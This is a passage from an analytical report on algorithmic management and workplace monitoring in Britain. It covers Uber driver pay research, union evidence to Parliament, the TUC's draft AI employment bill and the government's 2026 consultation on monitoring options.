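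Uber told TaxiPoint that it did not recognise the study's figures, and that UK drivers had taken home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before (*Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025). That total could have risen because more people were driving, so it does not answer the finding on hourly pay. Uber also called some of the study's claims "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, and pointed out that drivers see their potential earnings before they accept a trip. This helps drivers choose between jobs, but it does not show them whether someone else would have been offered more for the same trip.

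The study by Binns and colleagues shows that average pay fell, differences between drivers widened, and drivers could predict less than before. None of this shows discrimination by group. The study reports no comparison of pay by sex or ethnicity, and only 4% of its drivers, about ten people, were women.

The paper has a little evidence on the earlier steps of Towers's argument. It quotes Uber's chief executive telling investors in February 2024 that the company was targeting trips at drivers based on their preferences or "behavioral patterns that they're showing us". This supports her idea that past behaviour can shape what a driver is offered, but it does not establish that Uber offers less to people it expects to accept less.

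The drivers whose hourly pay held up or rose also tended to accept more of the jobs they were offered. This could still be consistent with Towers's argument, which implies that the least choosy drivers get the worst prices, because a driver who accepts almost everything waits less and could earn more per hour while getting less for each trip. A proper test would compare the offers that different drivers received for the same trip at the same moment.

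Women could also earn less without the kind of prediction Towers described. Zara, a driver in the Midlands interviewed for the TUC's 2026 report, avoids night work because she feels unsafe, so she misses the hours when prices are often highest. If many women do the same, they would earn less even under a pricing rule that treats everyone alike. Her account is a reason to look for such a gap, but one driver's experience is not enough to estimate its size.

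### Shifts and discipline in other workplaces

The TUC has much less evidence of software making decisions about workers outside delivery and gig work. According to About Manchester, the TUC says employers use automated decisions to allocate shifts and to choose whom to discipline or make redundant, but few cases in its testimony show how a decision was made from the data to the outcome. The main evidence on scheduling from Towers's project is the TUC's unrepresentative 2020 survey, in which 14% of respondents had experienced technology that made or informed decisions about shift timetables. That figure doesn't separate the two, so it would cover both a manager adjusting a suggested rota and a program issuing one by itself.

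*A snapshot of workers in Wales' understanding and experience of AI*, Williams's report for the TUC's Welsh organisation, gives the most detailed account of discipline. A union representative at a large delivery company said that when a worker stops for one minute, a yellow dot appears on a map and the system reports it to a manager. Managers had called workers in to justify stopping for a total of fifteen minutes over a week. The GPS record shows that a worker stopped but not the reason, which might be a conversation with a customer.

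Williams does not name the company. The dots resemble Royal Mail's. But when an MP asked Royal Mail in 2023 about a one-minute alarm, McAulay did not know of one and promised to check.

Workers at a large manufacturing site told the TUC that automated personnel management left "no benefit of the doubt, no grey area". A civil servant blamed the use of monitoring software on distrust of staff and pressure on budgets, and said the software damaged morale. These comments describe how workers experienced the systems, but not what data the software used or which decisions it made. The employers are anonymous, so they have had no opportunity to respond.

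### Effects on health

In January 2025 Towers told the parliamentary group on employment that these technologies could leave workers isolated, push them to an unsustainable pace and cause stress through constant assessment. The accounts from Amazon and the delivery company in Wales fit her points about pace and assessment. A parliamentary group on the future of work, quoted in Williams's report, also found in 2021 that pervasive monitoring and target-setting technologies were associated with "pronounced negative impacts on mental and physical wellbeing". Some of that harm may come from the jobs rather than the monitoring, because the jobs in which employers use it most may be stressful anyway.

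In its 2026 evidence to Parliament, the TUC also says that monitoring can intensify work and contribute to burnout, but it cites no study for this. The research it does cite on intensification concerns staff at an American technology company who chose to use generative AI and ended up taking on more tasks, not workers whose pace is set by a manager or a program.

Drivers in the TUC's 2026 report describe serious strain, which they mostly attribute to unpredictable pay and the hours they work to make up for it. Khurram, who drives in London, went from ten hours a day to twelve and sleeps at least two hours less. Zara works up to thirteen hours a day, six days a week, which leaves her isolated and anxious about bills. Mehmet had a heart attack after a slow day when he worried about missing his earnings target. Doctors found during the same hospital stay that he had diabetes, and it is unclear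 from his account how much the work contributed to the heart attack.

The interviews have no comparison group of drivers on fixed rates, so they cannot show that dynamic pay made people ill. They do suggest that it could by causing fatigue, which also endangers other people. Claude described couriers who were sleepy at the wheel, and Khurram said tiredness and frustration were leading drivers to make more mistakes on the road.

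## Evidence to Parliament and proposals to restrict monitoring

On 10 May 2023, Mary Towers gave evidence to a committee of MPs on the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, which the Conservative government had introduced to loosen the data protection rules that Britain inherited from the EU. She argued that the bill would weaken data protection impact assessments and subject access requests, two of the few legal tools unions had for finding out what workplace software does.

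### Objections to the 2023 data bill

The bill would have replaced the impact assessment with a lighter "assessment of high risk processing". According to Hansard, Towers said the existing assessment obliged employers to consult workers or their representatives, which gave unions a say before new technology was introduced. This overstated the law, which requires employers to seek their views only "where appropriate". But that rule still let a union representative ask why an employer had thought consultation inappropriate.

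Stephanie Peacock, a Labour MP, asked for examples of unions using the assessments successfully. Towers mentioned guidance and training that Prospect and other unions had produced, but no workplace where an assessment had changed a system. She also admitted that, from what unions had told her, very few employers knew about the obligation to consult. She saw this as a reason to publicise the duty and build on it.

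Andrew Pakes of Prospect gave a more practical reason for keeping the assessments. Employers must review them regularly, and a supplier may add monitoring to an ordinary office package after an employer has bought it. He cited Microsoft, which introduced a productivity score that could show managers how busy their teams were, and then retreated.

Towers's second objection was to a new test that would let employers refuse, or charge for, "vexatious or excessive" subject access requests. She feared that employers would turn down anyone who asked several times. A worker might have good reason to ask again, for example, if the first reply revealed a score she had never heard of and she needed to find out how the software calculated it. The bill would have made refusal easier, but existing law already let employers refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests and gave repetition as an example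 of excess.

Towers also criticised the bill for leaving out the equal right to data that she later described to the Royal Academy of Engineering. She said this right would let workers pool their data to look for discrimination or unequal pay. It would make research like the Oxford study of Uber's pay much easier, because the researchers had to rely on volunteers and a campaign group. The right would also need rules to protect colleagues who did not want to share their records, which Towers did not address in her answer.

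The minister, Sir John Whittingdale, asked whether the witnesses accepted that the bill, if the government got it right, would benefit their members through growth and jobs. Towers questioned whether fundamental rights had to conflict with growth, and said that dignity and healthy working conditions "can only be beneficial" to productivity. That is too strong as a general rule, because a firm might raise output for a while by shortening breaks. Pakes told the committee that Britain's more productive competitors combine more automation with more worker participation. The comparison suggests that participation need not hold back technology, but it doesn't show that participation caused the higher productivity.

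The bill never became law. It had passed the Commons and was in the Lords when the 2024 general election ended that Parliament. The Labour government then introduced its own bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. The Act left out the two changes that Towers had criticised most but kept others that the unions opposed.

| Issue in the 2023 bill | The unions' objection | Outcome in the 2025 Act |
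|---|---|---|
| A lighter assessment for high-risk processing | Workers would lose a route to consultation | Dropped; employers must still carry out full impact assessments |
| Refusal of "vexatious or excessive" access requests | Employers would have too much discretion | Dropped; the "manifestly unfounded or excessive" test remains, but employers need only make a reasonable and proportionate search |
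| Looser rules on automated decisions | Protection would fall below the GDPR's | Enacted, with the safeguards in Article 22C |
| A more flexible test for sending data abroad | Workers would lose track of their data | Enacted; protection abroad must be "not materially lower" than in the UK |
| No equal right to data and no collective role for unions | A missed opportunity | Still absent |

### The human rights submission

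Two months before the hearing, the TUC had sent written evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which was examining human rights at work. The TUC argued that monitoring now threatens private life because the devices are portable and can record much more than a supervisor could see. Workers take laptops and location trackers home, and some tools analyse emotion or sleep. The TUC was therefore concerned about intrusion into people's homes, feelings and private thoughts.

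The TUC based its legal argument on Allen and Masters's 2021 finding that Article 8 is adequate in principle but lacks binding guidance. Employers therefore could not look up whether they were allowed to monitor people at home by webcam, for example, and workers who objected had nothing definite to cite. The TUC asked for statutory guidance on how Article 8 and data protection law interact, particularly for people who work from home and for tools that make judgements about workers.

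Such guidance would help least in the private sector. Workers cannot sue a private company for breaching Article 8, although tribunals must interpret employment law in line with the right as far as they can. The ICO published guidance on monitoring that October, but it did not meet the TUC's request because it is not binding.

Allen and Masters similarly concluded that existing law could deal with discrimination caused by biased software, but only if workers could find out how it worked. Even then, workers might struggle to show whether the bias came from the developer, the data or their employer.

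### The TUC's demands and its draft bill

The TUC's written evidence included two demands from its 2021 manifesto: a statutory duty on employers to consult unions and workers before introducing new technology, and a statutory right for workers to disconnect from digital devices. The TUC also wanted workers to have a say when employers develop, buy, apply and review algorithmic systems, because an employer may already have signed a contract for a system by the time it is ready to launch.

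These demands became detailed legal text in Allen and Masters (2024), *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, which the TUC published that April. An advisory committee that included the trade body techUK, the personnel managers' institute CIPD and MPs from several parties commented on the drafting, but the policy was the TUC's own. The law firm Linklaters noted in *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like* that the bill had no government backing.

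Most of the duties apply when an employer uses an AI system for "high-risk" decision-making, which means decisions that could affect someone's legal rights or have similarly significant effects. The main provisions are these:

- **Risk assessment:** Before any high-risk decision-making begins, the employer must complete a Workplace AI Risk Assessment. It describes the system's purpose, logic and data, assesses the risks to health and safety, equality, privacy and human rights, and sets out measures to remove them. The employer must repeat it at least every 12 months.
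- **Consultation:** The employer must consult employees and workers directly. It must also begin consulting unions at least a month before the decision-making starts, and do so again every 12 months.
- **Explanation and human review:** Workers can ask for a personal explanation of a high-risk decision that harms them or might do so. They can also have a person reconsider a high-risk decision.
- **Data for unions:** Unions can obtain the data that employers collect about their members.
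- **Right to disconnect:** Employees gain this right, and dismissing someone for using it is automatically unfair.
- **Emotion recognition:** Employers may not use the technology in high-risk decisions that could be detrimental to a worker, employee or jobseeker.

The right to human review would cover more decisions than the present safeguards for automated decision-making. Article 22C protects the call-centre agent only if no person was meaningfully involved in cutting her shifts. Allen and Masters's proposal covers any decision "taken or supported by" an AI system, so she could ask for a human review even if her supervisor had listened to her calls, without having to argue about whether the supervisor's involvement was meaningful.

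In other ways the bill is narrower than its supporters might expect. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output. A program that deducts overtime after three late arrivals only follows a fixed rule, so the employer could argue that the bill does not apply. A keystroke log that a manager reads would probably fall outside the definition too, and so might Royal Mail's map of yellow dots. The right to disconnect covers employees but not the wider legal category of "workers", which includes Uber drivers.

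The ban on emotion recognition is also limited. The bill defines the technology broadly enough to include even cameras that infer a driver's attention from biometric data. An employer could probably still use such a camera to sound an alarm when a lorry driver nods off, but could not use its readings to discipline the driver. Very few people in the TUC's polls reported that facial recognition monitored their mood, so this ban would affect far fewer workers than restrictions on device monitoring or location tracking.

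The bill would make employers prove that their systems do not discriminate. Allen and Masters give employers a defence if they audited the system thoroughly before use and neither created nor modified it. Pakes had told MPs that very few British companies would develop their own AI products, so most employers could try to use this defence. The defence would give them a strong reason to audit, but a worker harmed by a bias that the audit missed could lose her claim against her employer.

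Others tried to get risk assessments into law through the Employment Rights Bill. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation, argued for two amendments that would have required employers to assess AI systems that might pose significant risks to employment rights and conditions. The amendments defined AI as a system that produces outputs "using algorithmic techniques", which would probably have covered the overtime rule as well. Parliament passed the Employment Rights Act 2025 without them.

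In its 2026 evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, the TUC still called for the risk assessments, human oversight and data rights in its own bill. It also wanted statutory collective bargaining to cover the introduction of new technology. Bargaining goes further than consultation because it aims for an agreement and could also cover what workers get in return, such as higher pay or shorter hours.

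### Consultation and bans

None of the TUC's main demands would outlaw ordinary monitoring. An employer that completed its risk assessment and consulted for a month could still install a system that most of its staff opposed. In 2023 Towers suggested a right to reject certain applications, which would have gone further, but only where an employer had agreed to it with a union.

IPPR suggested in 2023 that the law should forbid keystroke monitoring. A ban would protect people in workplaces without a union, who may have nobody to negotiate for them, even if their employer was unwilling to listen. But it would stop workers from accepting a use they considered reasonable, such as a short security investigation. Employers could get around a narrow ban by switching to screenshots or logs of open applications, which may reveal just as much.

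By negotiating, Prospect could accept GPS tracking for safety while opposing its use in performance reviews. A ban on the technology would have ruled out both uses. But managers do not always keep to agreements, as Royal Mail's bar chart showed. Collective agreements in Britain are not usually enforceable in court, so a duty to consult would need some other way to hold employers to them.

### The 2026 government consultation

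Before the 2024 election, Labour promised in its *Plan to Make Work Pay* that, "at a minimum", proposals to introduce surveillance technologies would be subject to consultation and negotiation with unions or elected staff representatives, with a view to agreement. The government asked for views on workplace monitoring from 8 July to 30 September 2026. Ministers repeated the promise in their foreword without the words "at a minimum", and then offered it as one of three options:

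- **Option A, a statutory code of practice.** Tribunals would take the code into account in existing types of claim, such as unfair dismissal. If a worker won and the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, the tribunal could adjust compensation by up to 25%, so an award of £8,000 could rise to £10,000.
- **Option B, a legal duty to consult and negotiate.** Employers would have to discuss new monitoring, or significant changes to it, with a view to reaching agreement. They could still go ahead without agreement.
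- **Option C, non-statutory guidance.** The government would publish examples, checklists and advice, which employers could ignore without any new penalty.

The UK government said it had no settled preference and that doing nothing remained "a legitimate outcome" if the evidence did not show a clear problem. Its proposals, unlike the TUC's draft bill, cover monitoring with or without AI. They would apply in England, Wales and Scotland.

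The differences are easier to see for one employer, say an insurance company that wants to log its staff's keystrokes all day:

| Legal position | What the insurer must do first | Can it proceed if staff object? |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Inform staff, assess the data protection risks and consider consulting | Yes, if the monitoring is otherwise lawful |
| Option A | The same, with a code that could count against it in a later claim | Yes |
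| Option B | Consult and negotiate as well | Yes, in the basic proposal |
| Option C | The same as now, with clearer advice | Yes |
| The TUC's draft bill | Nothing extra, unless AI uses the log in high-risk decisions; then a risk assessment and consultation | Yes |
| A ban on keystroke monitoring | It cannot use this method | No |

The code in Option A does little for employees who stay in their jobs, because those who put up with constant monitoring may have no claim in which a tribunal could consider the code. The government accepts this limit. It also accepts that people with "worker" status, such as many gig workers, can bring fewer kinds of claim than employees. The code would still come closest to the binding guidance that the TUC requested in 2023, if it explained how to balance an employer's reasons for monitoring against workers' privacy.

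The strength of Option B depends on details that the government left open. A light version would only require an employer to provide information, hear comments and record how it had considered them. A stronger version would set minimum consultation periods and require the employer to negotiate. The government also asked whether employers should need agreement from workers' representatives, in effect a veto, in specified high-risk cases. It asked too whether an employer that failed to consult should have to suspend the system until it had done so, which would probably worry a large company much more than a modest fine.

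Cantwell-Corn and Rhodes, not Towers, wrote the TUC's response of 28 September. They welcomed the consultation and quoted the original promise in full, including "at a minimum" and an assurance that the new rules would not override collective agreements on surveillance. They argued that employers introduce monitoring without the negotiation needed to adopt it fairly and effectively, which damages trust and wastes workers' expertise, citing a 2020 survey of 7,500 Prospect members. More than 70% of those members had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. The survey was six years old, covered one union's members and asked about technology in general, so it supports their point about consulting workers better than any claim about monitoring in 2026.

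The CWU strongly supported Option B and would accept a code only as a supplement, according to the CWU Eastern No5 Branch. It wanted consultation before employers finalise a purchase, with access to their impact assessments and details of any automated decisions. It also asked for workers to have "ownership interests" in data about them and a share of the gains from new technology, through better pay or shorter hours. The union warned that likely business opposition might deter the government from choosing Option B.

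The government's paper sets out the probable grounds for that opposition. Smaller firms may have no personnel department to run a consultation, and delays could put employers off useful technology. Software also changes gradually, through pilots and updates, whereas existing consultation duties mostly concern single events such as mass redundancies. This last problem is the hardest to solve, because if every update required consultation, neither managers nor union representatives could keep up, but if only the first installation did, an employer could install a simple log and add automated scoring later. Limiting repeat consultations to significant changes would help, though employers and unions would argue over what counts as significant.

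Lawyers for business are also concerned about complexity. In *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces*, Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026) asked whether the proposals would make the rules clearer or simply add to those that companies already have to follow. The objection applies to both a code and a new duty, and the government acknowledges that a code plus separate guidance could be harder to navigate.

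The government's evidence for the benefits of consultation is fairly weak. The government cites research by the pollster Gallup in which business units with above-average employee engagement were more than twice as likely to succeed. Gallup's "engagement" describes how committed employees are to their work, not whether their employer consulted them about software. Teams may also be more engaged because they are succeeding.

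The government was still considering its options on 3 December, according to *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026). Option B would take the longest, because it needs primary legislation and the promise on surveillance is not part of the Employment Rights Act 2025, as the law firm Osborne Clarke points out in *Workplace surveillance technologies*. Ministers could issue a code under a 1992 Act already in force, although Parliament would have to approve the code.
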